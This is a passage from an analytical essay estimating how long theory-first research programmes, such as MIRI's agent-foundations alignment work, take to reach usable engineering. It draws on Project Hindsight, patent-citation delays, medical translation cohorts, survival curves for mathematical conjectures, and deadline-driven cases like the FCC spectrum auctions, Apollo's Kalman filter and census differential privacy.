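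Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. Defence officials wanted to know how to manage research for military needs, and their own staff concluded that research aimed at those needs was the most productive. The National Science Foundation funds research without such aims, and its staff worked closely with the TRACES researchers, who concluded that this kind of research was essential. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, and when two Hindsight teams independently studied the same torpedo, the larger list of events included about 90 percent of those on the smaller one. But both teams followed the same rules, so we can't judge the rules by their agreement.

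Both studies can be roughly right about their own subjects. Engineers who are improving an established technology seldom need new fundamental science, while those who create a new kind of technology often depend on science that is decades old. The prospects of a theory-first programme therefore depend heavily on which situation it is in. MIRI's founding argument was that alignment requires a new kind of technology, and that the science it needs does not yet exist. Neither study includes a clear example of people who set out to produce such missing science by a certain date.

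Hindsight took about 40 person-years, and nobody has repeated it on the same scale. Researchers who study the question today mostly use patents, which take less work to analyse.

### Patents and the papers they cite

Inventors applying for a patent must list earlier work relevant to their invention, which often includes scientific papers. The economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) used these references to connect 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research papers. Jones discusses the results in Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017).

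They measured how far each paper was from the nearest patent by counting the citations linking the two. Suppose a mathematician publishes a theorem in 1985. In 1998 a computer scientist cites it in a paper on correcting errors in data, and in 2005 a company cites the computer scientist's paper in a patent application. The 1998 paper has a distance of 1, because a patent cites it directly, and a delay of 7 years. The theorem has a distance of 2 and a delay of 20 years. If another company later cited the theorem directly, the theorem's distance would fall to 1, since only the shortest route counts. Patents also have distances, so one that cites no papers but cites the company's 2005 patent has a distance of 2.

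When a patent cited a paper directly, the average delay was about 6.7 years. Indirect links took longer, typically up to about 20 years. Jones considered this quick and told Kellogg Insight that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future".

Patents in computer science, nanotechnology and biomaterials were among the most likely to cite research papers. Mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent, though many had indirect links. Agent foundations is mathematical, but its results are meant for computer science, so it isn't obvious which field to compare it with. If its results have to pass through several other papers before an engineer can use them, 20 years is a better guide to the delay than 6.7.

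The papers and the patents linked to them also usually came from different people. Universities and other non-profit institutions produced nearly 80 percent of the papers that patents cited directly, while companies owned most of the patents. Nate Soares hoped that MIRI could pass its understanding on to those who would need it. This kind of handover is evidently normal, but it requires somebody outside the programme to notice the theory and want it.

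Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80 percent of papers with at least one citation were connected to a later patent through a chain of citations. Such a chain shows only that each document cited the previous one, so the figure does not measure how often basic research succeeds. If a physicist cites a theorem in passing and an engineer's patent cites the physicist for an unrelated measurement, the theorem still counts as connected to the patent. The figure also leaves out papers that nobody cited.

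Even a direct citation is weak evidence that an inventor used a paper. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019), in *In-Text Patent Citations*, compared the references on a patent's front page, which researchers usually count, with those in the text that describes the invention. Only 24 percent of the academic articles cited on front pages also appeared in the text, and 31 percent of those cited in the text appeared on the front page. Only about one in six of the articles cited in either place appeared in both. Researchers who counted the references in the text would therefore be studying a largely different set of links, and could well find a different delay.

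Other researchers have reported quite different delays. The European Research Council, which funds basic research in Europe, examined 6,671 projects it had supported between 2007 and 2016. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports that an average of 3.7 years passed between a paper's publication and its citation in a patent application.

The ERC figure is lower partly because the council's papers were all fairly recent, so patents had not yet had time to cite those with long delays. If patents cite three papers from 2014 after 3, 6 and 12 years, the average delay is 7 years, but somebody who checks in 2022 sees only the first two citations and gets 4.5, because the third is censored. Ahmadpoor and Jones had papers going back to 1945, so they could observe much longer delays.

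In clean energy the delay seems to be growing. In *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020) found that the average time between a scientific finding and its use in a clean energy patent had risen from about five to about eight years since the 1980s. They also found that clean technologies depended more on science than "dirty" ones did. The longer delay could mean that scientific findings have become harder to turn into inventions, or that inventors now cite more old papers because they are easier to search. Either way, the increase doesn't support the idea that findings are automatically put to use faster as technology advances.

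| What the clock measures | Delay |
|---|---|
| Directed basic research to use in a weapon's design | 9 years (median) |
| Undirected basic research to use in a weapon's design | 20 years or more in some cases |
| Paper to an American patent that cites it directly | 6.7 years (average) |
| Paper to an American patent through other papers or patents | Typically up to about 20 years |
| Paper from an ERC project to a patent application that cites it | 3.7 years (average, recent papers only) |
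| Scientific finding to a clean energy patent | About 5 years in the 1980s, later about 8 |

These clocks all start when somebody already has a result, so they leave out theory time altogether.

### From patent to working system

The patent figures also count inventions too early to show whether they became usable technologies. Inventors can get an American patent by describing how an invention would work, without building it. An invention can therefore be patented while it is still near the bottom of NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which runs from the observation of a basic principle to a system proven in operation. Perrons and colleagues distinguish producing knowledge, translating it into working technologies, and bringing those technologies to market. They measure the middle stage, and even there a patent is only a rough sign that a working prototype exists.

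Most of the work usually comes after the first demonstration. The median technological event in Hindsight cost about $45,000. The investigators estimated that getting such an idea from an initial demonstration to the point where engineers could put it into a weapon cost roughly another $675,000, about 15 times as much. If alignment theory is similar, a convincing small-scale demonstration accounts for only a small part of the cost of producing what practitioners need.

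Once the department had decided to build a weapon, however, it could be quick. The Hound Dog missile took about three years to develop, from 1956 to 1959. The C-141 aircraft entered service in October 1964, three and a half years after its contract of April 1961. The navy was considering a navigation satellite by early 1958 and had an operational one in orbit by the end of 1963. These systems took three to six years, but their engineers could draw on decades of earlier science and a large stock of components.

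The first Polaris missile had a very tight schedule. Its designers settled the main technical requirements only in 1957, and the missile entered service in 1960. They managed this partly by using little new technology. The launch system relied mainly on pre-1945 methods for launching torpedoes, and part of the missile's suspension came from the gear that stops aircraft when they land on ships. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wrote that the schedule "allowed no freedom for long-lead-time efforts". Later versions of Polaris used far more new technology. To meet the deadline, the designers chose a version of the problem that they could solve with what they had, which is possible only if a less ambitious system is good enough.

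If a directed scientific result takes nine years to reach a weapon's design, and the weapon then takes three to six years to develop, the total is roughly 12 to 15 years. The real total may be shorter because the stages overlap, as they did for Lance and Minuteman. This estimate is probably the best available from the backward-looking studies for translation time when engineers want the result and have plenty of money.

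Commercial technologies can take much longer. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross et al., 2018) found that technologies for supplying and using energy took from 20 to almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread use. Much of that time went on building factories, cutting costs and persuading people to buy. A method can count as usable engineering well before it is widespread, so these figures overstate how long most theory-first programmes take to deliver it. They would be a closer match for a programme that fails unless nearly everyone adopts its results. Some people think alignment is like this, because one developer who ignores a safety method could cause a disaster.

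### Delay without a success rate

Studies that start with finished technologies and work backwards can measure how long successes took, but not how often attempts succeed. For example, if 100 groups each try to develop a theory and turn it into engineering, 50 might succeed in one hypothetical world and only 2 in another. If every success takes nine years, such a study will report a nine-year delay in both worlds, even though success is 25 times as common in the first.

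The missing number is easy to see if we write the problem as

chance of success in time = chance of success at all × chance that the delay is short enough, given success.

Studies that look back from finished technologies help estimate only the last term. With a 12-year deadline, groups in the first scenario have a 50 percent chance of meeting it and groups in the second have a 2 percent chance, although the delay is the same in both. These studies miss slow successes as well as failures, so even their estimate of the last term is probably too high. For example, a study finished in 1967 can't include a theory that engineers first used in 1975.

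Isenson acknowledged that Hindsight had no control group. He said it had not investigated failures because they are extremely hard to define. His example was Navaho, a missile that the American air force developed in the 1950s but never put into service, partly because ballistic missiles overtook it. Engineers reused so much of the work that investigators kept finding it in later systems, including inertial navigation, flight computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines, so it would be odd to call the project a waste of money. Failure is easier to define for a programme with a deadline, because its members have said what they want and when. By that standard Navaho failed, and its contributions to other missiles are a separate benefit.

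Leaving out failures also distorts the lessons people draw from successes. Hindsight looked closely at a few important scientific contributions and found that, in each case, experts had disagreed sharply about the idea, and its originator had left the group and found money elsewhere. It concluded that the department should keep many independent sources of funding. That may be good advice, but scientists with bad ideas also fall out with their colleagues and look for other funders. The sample excluded them, so it can't show whether scientists who do this are more likely than others to be right.

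The ERC came closest to measuring how often research leads to usable technology, because it started with funded projects instead of finished products. Patent applicants had cited work from 40 percent of them, a share that Science|Business expected to rise, at least for projects funded under later programmes. But a citation in a patent application does not show that anyone built a system people rely on, and most of these scientists had not promised to build one. To estimate the chance of success, researchers have to pick promising results before the outcomes are known and then follow them, as some medical researchers have done from the date of publication.

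## Studies that follow promising findings and open problems forward

A forward study starts with a list of promising results and records what became of each one. Researchers often compile the list years later from old journals, which works as long as they select results using only what was in print at the start of the period studied. The list then includes failures as well as successes, so researchers can calculate a success rate. Medical researchers have done this for discoveries that promised a treatment, and others have done something similar for mathematical conjectures, which are precise statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

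### A hundred medical promises

The best-known study is *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003). They screened 25,190 papers published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, and found 562 that used words such as "therapy" or "vaccine" (Lovell-Badge, 2013, *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*). Of these, 101 clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease that was still experimental. They then checked how far each promise had got by October 2002, about 20 years later.

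| Stage reached | Number | Share of all promises | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear promise in a journal | 101 | 100% | |
| At least one randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one favourable randomised trial | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Wide clinical use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Of the 101 promising findings, five had led to licensed treatments after 20 years. Only one reached wide use, a class of drugs called ACE inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. The success rate was therefore about 5 percent if success means licensing and 1 percent if it means wide use. Both rates are uncertain because there were so few successes. Five out of 101 is compatible with a true licensing rate of anything from about 2 to 11 percent.

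The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. In a 2003 commentary on the study, William Crowley divided its one widespread success by all 25,000 or so papers. Campaigners against animal research later quoted the result, 0.004 percent, as the share of animal experiments that benefit human health. Lovell-Badge, a developmental geneticist, rightly objected that nobody had followed up the other 25,089 papers, so we can't count them as failures.

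Lovell-Badge also found successes that came too late for the study. Regulators later approved two rotavirus vaccines based on work in one of the 101 papers, and licensed eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness. Including these, at least seven promises led to a licence and at least two to wide use. Lovell-Badge was writing for a group that defends animal research and had no complete list to check, but the examples are sound. They show why a success rate needs a time limit, since late successes count when asking whether a discovery will ever be useful but are failures under a 20-year deadline.

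Crowley also objected that the keyword search missed papers on growth hormone and on cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, although both led to successful treatments. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA would have failed the same search. This gap is serious for estimating how much basic research has contributed to medicine. It matters less for theory-first programmes, whose members by definition have said what they want to build.

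### Why most promises were never tested

Of the 101 promising findings, 74 never had a randomised trial, so most were not refuted by one. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that if nobody had published a human study within 10 to 12 years, nobody was likely to do so later. So although some successes came late, most of the other findings would probably not have succeeded with more time.

The strongest predictor of human testing was whether a company was involved. When one of a paper's authors worked in industry, testing came about eight times as fast (plausible range 3 to 19). Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, took this to mean that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom pick up findings made elsewhere. The data also fit the possibility that companies joined the projects that were closest to being useful. If Ioannidis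 is right, the finding is discouraging for MIRI's plan to hand its theory over to others.

Ioannidis offered two explanations for the low success rate. The system for turning discoveries into treatments may work badly, or many of the promises may have been premature, because biologists in the 1980s studied one or a few molecular pathways in diseases that turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Stroke research provides some evidence for the first explanation. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) cites a survey of 1,026 treatments that scientists had tried on animals with strokes. The treatments later tested in humans had worked about as well in animals as the rest, so the best candidates weren't reliably advancing to human testing. Basic scientists and doctors also read little of each other's work. Papers cited the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*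 404,397 times in 2005, but only nine of those citations came from the leading journal on new infectious diseases.

### Other medical cohorts

Few researchers have repeated the exercise. *Animal to human translation* reviewed similar studies. Its reviewers already knew of three and hoped to find several more, but found only the 2003 one. One of the three followed 51 requests for ethical approval of animal experiments, which are an unusually good starting point because scientists write them before they have any results. It found very little benefit to patients, but it allowed only ten years for benefits to appear, which the reviewers thought might be too short.

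Another study, by Dan Hackam, looks more encouraging. According to *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena*, Hackam took 76 treatments from highly cited animal studies and found that human trials had confirmed 37 percent and contradicted 18 percent, while 45 percent had not yet been tested. But some of the animal studies may have become highly cited because their treatments later worked in people. Choosing studies by citations would then make the success rate too high.

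The largest recent count is by Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They examined 281 therapies, drawn from published reviews, whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent a randomised trial and 5 percent approval. The approval rate matches the 2003 study's, but it averages very different fields. None of the 16 therapies for mental health disorders had been approved, compared with 1 percent of the 166 for heart and circulatory disease, including stroke, and 20 percent of the 15 for cancer. The cancer figure is based on only three approvals, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is real.

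Counts like these also depend on what we call a success. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small animals, published between 1990 and 2010. About 20 percent of the studies led to human trials. From these the team identified 83 drugs whose later history they could classify:

- Three won approval as a new type of drug for the injury that researchers had treated in animals.
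- Four more won approval for that injury with some qualification, such as following an earlier drug of the same type.
- Another 29 had approval only for some other condition. Statins are an example, since doctors prescribe them for high cholesterol.

The success rate among the same 83 drugs is therefore 4, 8 or 43 percent, depending on whether we count one, two or all three of these groups. The strictest figure, 4 percent, is the closest to usable engineering, which has to serve the purpose the researchers had in mind. Even 4 percent is too high as a rate for all promising animal results, because the 83 exclude drugs that never reached human trials.

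### From discovery to accepted treatment

In 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues studied 32 treatments whose benefits were reported in papers published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. They measured the time from the first description of each substance to the highly cited paper. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years, according to the cancer surgeon David Gorski's account in Science-Based Medicine, *the life cycle of translational research*. Because the study worked backward from successful treatments, it can't give a success rate.

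That median combines two different groups. Treatments whose benefits held up had taken about 17 years, while those that later research contradicted or weakened had taken 44. The second group included vitamin E and oestrogen, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they greatly improved survival. The 44 years therefore include long periods when nobody was trying to develop these treatments for that purpose, so 17 years is the better guide to how long real successes took. That is still nearly twice the nine years that Project Hindsight found between directed basic research and its use in weapons.

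The selection also has some odd gaps. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog, noted that it left out bone marrow transplants, antibody treatments for cancer and every kind of gene test. This is probably because papers about common diseases collect more citations. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable, because they measured different things between different points.

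Gorski gives an example closer to a theory-first programme. In 1971 Judah Folkman drew on a theory of how tumours grow to propose treating cancer by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. Doctors waited about 30 years for a treatment of this kind that they could use.

### How far medicine's trials limit the comparison

In most countries, a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown regulators through trials that the drug is safe and effective. Software engineers face no such rule and can try a new method the week it is published. We should therefore expect findings to take longer to reach practice in medicine than in AI, and some promising medical findings to fail only because nobody would pay for a trial.

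Trials don't account for all of the delay. Ineichen and colleagues found that therapies that reached human studies took a median of five years to get there from the first animal study, and those that reached approval took a median of ten years from the same starting point. These medians come from different sets of therapies, and only 14 were approved, but they suggest that about half of the delay came before testing in humans began.

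Trials also show which promising findings were wrong. Of the 27 findings in the 2003 study that had a randomised trial, eight had no favourable one. Without trials, doctors might have adopted some of these eight, and a historian would have recorded them as successes. Trials can still miss problems. Entwistle and colleagues found major safety concerns after approval for six of the seven drugs approved for the injury that researchers had studied in animals. A field that tests its methods less strictly than medicine may report faster and more frequent success partly because its researchers have not noticed their failures. A mistake in alignment could be catastrophic, so it's far from clear that developers should want a lower standard of proof than doctors do.

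### Censored cases and survival curves

Medical cohorts, like the patent studies, measure only translation time. To learn about theory time, we need to know how long questions stay open. Mathematics has the best records of this, but many conjectures are still open, so they are censored cases.

Suppose mathematicians solved conjecture A after 10 years, C after 30 and D after 60, while B is still open after 20 years and E after 80. If we looked only at the solved ones, we would get a median of 30 years and ignore that E has already stayed open longer than any of them did. If we instead counted B and E as solved today, the median would still be 30 years.

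A better approach is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each open case for as long as we have observed it. Each time somebody solves a conjecture, we ask how many had lasted that long and what share of them remained open afterwards. We then multiply these shares together:

| Years since posed | Conjectures observed this long | Solved at this point | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
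| 10 | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) | A | 4/5 = 80% |
| 30 | 3 (C, D, E) | C | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 60 | 2 (D, E) | D | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

B counts at year 10 because we know it was still open then. It drops out at year 20 because we don't know what happens to it afterwards. A graph of the last column against time is a survival curve, which first falls below 50 percent at year 60. The median is therefore 60 years, twice what we got by the other methods.

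The method assumes that cases which drop out would have behaved like those that remain. This assumption fails if, for example, recent conjectures are much harder than old ones. A survival curve also has no median if it never falls to 50 percent. Ineichen and colleagues therefore could not say how long a typical therapy takes to reach approval, and their ten-year figure covers only those that were approved.

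### How long conjectures stay open

In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland that the P versus NP problem had about a 50 percent chance of being settled by 2024. The problem, posed in 1971, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They based the forecast on 18 mathematical problems that had all been solved, and readers soon complained that this sample was biased.

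Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled and 84 open. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. This growth makes a list of solved problems even more misleading, because only old conjectures can show long waits, and there are fewer of them. According to their equations, if each conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, the true average wait is 100 years, but the average among those already solved would be about 33.

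A constant 1 percent chance per year was also the simplest model that fitted their data. The share still open after t years is then

share still open = e^(−rt), with r = 0.01,

and half of the conjectures are solved after 0.693 / r, or about 69 years. This is the half-life.

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and drew a survival curve by the Kaplan–Meier method. The best-fitting exponential had a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. It is easy to think that the two studies agree because both mention 100 years, but for Hisano and Sornette that is the average wait, and for Bergal it is the half-life. Putting both through the same formula shows the difference:

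| | Hisano and Sornette | Bergal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Chance of a solution within 10 years | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a solution within 20 years | 18% | 11% |
| Chance of a solution within 50 years | 39% | 26% |

Hisano and Sornette fitted their model to 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, after excluding any that had lasted less than 20 years. If the small sample were the only source of error, the half-life they estimated would probably lie between about 50 and 95 years. Bergal's estimate falls outside that range, so the choice of conjectures and method must matter too. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other mathematical forms, which fitted about equally well. They thought the data too sparse, and the growth in the number of mathematicians too disruptive, to draw a meaningful conclusion. Both datasets predate the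 second half of 2026, when AI systems and people using them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

Hisano and Sornette gave a best guess of 41 percent that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. This seems to be the wrong number for a forecast made in 2012. Under their model, a problem posed in 1971 has a 41 percent chance of being solved within 53 years, but this one had already gone unsolved for 41 years. Because the model assumes a constant yearly chance of a solution, the forecast should have covered only the remaining 12 years, which gives 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Forecasts for other problems that have been open for some time should likewise count only the years still to come.

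### Which way each sample is biased

The medical figures probably overstate how often an ordinary laboratory finding leads to a treatment, because the papers came from the most prestigious journals and their authors thought the results good enough to promise a use.

For mathematics, relying on famous conjectures probably biases the estimate towards long waits. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 questions, answer 70 within five years and forget them, while the other 30 stay open and become famous. A study of the famous ones could find a half-life of a century, even though most of the 100 took less than five years. Hisano and Sornette believed their list was missing many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades. Bergal points out that people may also forget old conjectures that nobody ever solved, which would bias the estimate towards short waits. The bias towards long waits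 seems likely to be larger, so a newly posed question should have better prospects than the table suggests. For a question that several capable people have already failed to answer over a decade, the famous conjectures are a fairer comparison.

Conjectures also differ from a theory-first programme's questions in other ways, some of which make the programme's task harder. A conjecture is precise from the start, whereas agent foundations still has to turn philosophy into mathematics, which MIRI itself considered the harder step. Hisano and Sornette also counted disproved conjectures as solved, but a disproof may be no use to an engineer who needed the conjecture to be true. On the other hand, the time a conjecture stays open includes periods when nobody is working on it, so a well-funded team that gives a problem its full attention might solve it in much less time than the half-life.

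## Theory-led programmes with a fixed date

Medical researchers and mathematicians seldom have a fixed deadline. Five well-known programmes did, although one deadline was only the researchers' own forecast. Because these programmes are so well known, we can't use them to estimate a base rate, but we can check whether maturity at start predicts which programmes finish on time.

### The American spectrum auctions

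In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the country's civilian airwaves, to begin auctioning radio licences by July 1994. The FCC had no experience of auctions (Milgrom, 2004, *Putting Auction Theory to Work*). It used to hold hearings to decide which applicant most deserved a licence, which could take years. In the 1980s it switched to lotteries for mobile phone licences, and these attracted thousands of speculators who had no intention of running a phone company.

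Economists had been developing a theory of auctions since 1961, when William Vickrey began to analyse them as games. One format he studied was the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay, so bidding less only risks losing the item at a price you would have accepted, and bidding more only risks paying more than it is worth to you. In the 1970s Robert Wilson studied auctions of items such as oil fields, which are worth about the same to every bidder although nobody knows how much. The winner tends to be someone who has overestimated the value, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

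Most of this theory was about selling one item. The FCC had to sell many licences, and the value of one to a phone company depended on which others it got. New Zealand's government had already had trouble selling multiple licences. In 1990, on the advice of consultants, it sold nearly identical television licences in separate second-price auctions with sealed bids. Bidders had to guess which licences their rivals would bid on. In an extreme case, a firm that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government raised NZ$36 million.

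To see what went wrong, suppose a government is selling two identical licences, X and Y, to three firms that each want one. A licence is worth $10 million to firm A, $8 million to B and $5 million to C. If A and B happen to bid on X while C bids on Y, then A wins X for $8 million, B gets nothing, and C gets Y for free. The winners value the licences at $15 million in total, whereas A and B would have valued them at $18 million.

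Wilson and a former student, Paul Milgrom, were advising the phone company Pacific Bell. They proposed a simultaneous ascending auction, and Preston McAfee independently proposed a similar one. The FCC adopted a version with these rules:

- The FCC offers all the licences at once and takes bids in rounds.
- In each round, firms bid on any licences they like. A new bid must beat the current highest one by a set amount, such as 5 or 10 percent.
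- After each round, everyone sees the highest bid on every licence.
- Bidding stays open on all the licences until a round passes with no new bids on any of them.
- Under an "activity rule", a firm that has been bidding for ten licences can't start bidding for eleven late in the auction. This discourages firms from waiting to see what everyone else does.

In the example, the three firms would keep switching to whichever licence was cheaper. C would drop out once both prices passed $5 million, and A and B would get one licence each at about that price.

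In March 1994 Milgrom told the Stanford University News Service that this was the first time anyone had used game theory to predict the effects of auction rules, tested the predictions in a laboratory, and designed a better federal auction from the results. *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2021) gives a more modest account. It traces the idea to charity events, where guests write rising bids on a sheet beside each item, and reports that existing theory offered little help with the detailed choices. Milgrom did not publish a proof that the design works well until 2000. The proof assumes that firms bid straightforwardly and that the licences are substitutes, so that a price rise for one never makes a firm want fewer of the others. A firm that needs two licences to run a business could still end up stuck with only one.

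Experiments and software filled much of the gap between the theory and a working auction. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes how experimenters tested broad rules while the FCC was still choosing among them, then helped to develop the software and manage the first auctions. Milgrom had the design programmed in Excel, with a spreadsheet for each bidder that checked bids against the activity rule, which helped persuade the FCC's staff that the design was practical. Some economists wanted to let firms bid on packages of licences, but the FCC left package bidding out because there were too many details to settle in the time available. Even after the first auctions, *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs* (Ledyard, Porter and Rangel, 1997) described a "huge gap" between theory, scientific evidence and practice in complex auctions.

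The first auction opened on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million in five days. Bazelon, Beider and Moore judged in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, that the design had mostly worked well. Cramton points out that similar licences sold for similar prices, which had not happened in New Zealand. A later auction for small businesses went less well. The FCC let winners pay over ten years, and several defaulted. Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, estimated that selling four large regional licences would have been more efficient than selling the 493 small ones in that auction.

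Economists disagree more about how much credit theory deserves than about how the auctions turned out. Klemperer (2002), who helped design Britain's spectrum auction, thinks most of the auction literature is of "second-order importance" for practical design, which he considers mostly elementary economics. Brock, in *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform*, agrees that the theory of 1993 could not directly determine the format. *A tale of two auctions* (2008) criticises the participants' own accounts as boastful and incomplete. By contrast, *An Insider's View of FCC Spectrum Auctions* credits the collaboration between government and academic economists, and says the FCC would not have adopted the design without it. The theorists seem to have contributed a good understanding of how bidders respond to rules, more than theorems specifying which rules to use.

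### Navigation for Apollo

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. To steer there and back, navigators had to estimate a spacecraft's position and velocity from imperfect measurements, and the onboard computer had very little memory.

Rudolf Kalman had published a suitable method in March 1960. A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single quantity, such as distance, the steps are:

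gain = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × P

Here P is the variance of the prediction, which is the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the computer predicts that a spacecraft is 1,000 km from the Moon, with a typical error of 4 km, and an instrument measures 1,010 km, with a typical error of 2 km. Then P is 16, R is 4 and the gain is 0.8, so the new estimate is 1,008 km. Its variance is 3.2, so its typical error is about 1.8 km, smaller than that of the prediction or the measurement. The computer then uses the laws of motion to predict the next position and repeats the steps. It has to store only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, not the earlier measurements.

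The theory was already mature at the start. NASA's *Theory and Application of Kalman Filtering* describes the filter as an extension of several established techniques, including least squares, which Carl Friedrich Gauss used in the early nineteenth century, and Norbert Wiener's work on filtering from the 1940s. Even so, few engineers immediately saw its use. According to Song's *Honoring a legacy algorithm* (2016), Stanley Schmidt, who led a group studying spacecraft trajectories at NASA's Ames Research Center, had trouble understanding Kalman's paper. SpaceRef reports that other electrical engineers had rejected the work.

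Schmidt also had to extend the theory, because Kalman's equations were for linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, and gravity is not linear. He treated the curved relationships as straight lines near the current best estimate, and recalculated the lines as the estimate changed. Engineers now call this an extended Kalman filter. By the summer of 1961 Schmidt's team had a practical application, the first publicly known one according to McGee and Schmidt (1985) in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace*. So the remaining theory took little more than a year, and the team did most of it before Kennedy announced a date.

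Getting the method into flight took several more years. Rounding errors in a small computer could make the calculated variance negative, which a true variance can never be, and the filter would then fail. James Potter, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoided this by storing the square root of the variance, because its square could not be negative. George Schmidt, an engineer at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, applied Kalman filtering to the unit that sensed the spacecraft's motion, as Hack the Moon's *Apollo Block II System With Operator George Schmidt* recounts. Apollo 8 carried the first crew around the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 11 landed the following July.

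Apollo met its date, but how much the filter mattered is debatable. On the way to the Moon, controllers relied mainly on tracking from Earth, with the onboard system as a backup. Astronauts depended on the filter more when two spacecraft had to meet in lunar orbit. Others also developed methods like Kalman's. Peter Swerling had published one in 1959, and Richard Battin developed one for Apollo at MIT. Without Kalman's paper, NASA would probably still have had a similar method in time, which is another sign of how mature the theory was.

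### Differential privacy in the 2020 census

Congress requires the Census Bureau to send each state the population counts it needs for redrawing electoral districts within a year of census day. For the 2020 census, the deadline was the end of March 2021. The Bureau must also keep individual answers confidential. In 2010 it did this partly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere in the same state. It later tried to reconstruct individual records from its own published tables. The Bureau's *Deploying differential privacy for the 2020 census of pop and housing* reports that this attack re-identified data from 17 percent of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data, have argued that chance could explain much of the attack's apparent success.

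The Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith had defined in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method M for publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Your record can raise the probability of any published result by at most about 11 percent if ε is 0.1, and by a factor of up to 2.7 if ε is 1. Statisticians meet the condition by adding random noise. For a simple count, the average error is about 1/ε, or 10 people when ε is 0.1 and one person when ε is 1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a city of 100,000 but could make the figure for a block of 30 people useless.

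Officials can therefore use the theory to work out how much accuracy they lose for a given amount of privacy, but not to decide how much to give up. The guarantee attracted the Bureau because it has a mathematical proof. Philip Leclerc, a Bureau researcher, told a National Academies workshop that such proofs offer strong protection even against data and computers that attackers may have in the future.

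The Bureau had already used differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, an online tool showing where people live and work. John Abowd became its chief scientist in 2016, aiming to modernise how it protected data. But a census has millions of small areas and many overlapping tables, and Abowd (2021) says in *Differential Privacy and the 2020 Census in the United States* that the new system required both original science and solutions to large-scale production problems.

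*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) explains the result. The algorithm adds noise to selected counts, starting with the whole country and working down to individual blocks. It then adjusts the noisy counts so that none are negative or fractional and smaller areas add up to larger ones. As a matter of policy, the Bureau left certain figures exact, including each state's total population. It also had to divide an overall "privacy-loss budget" among geographic levels and tables, as the National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025) describes. Giving block counts a larger share makes them more accurate but leaves less for everything else.

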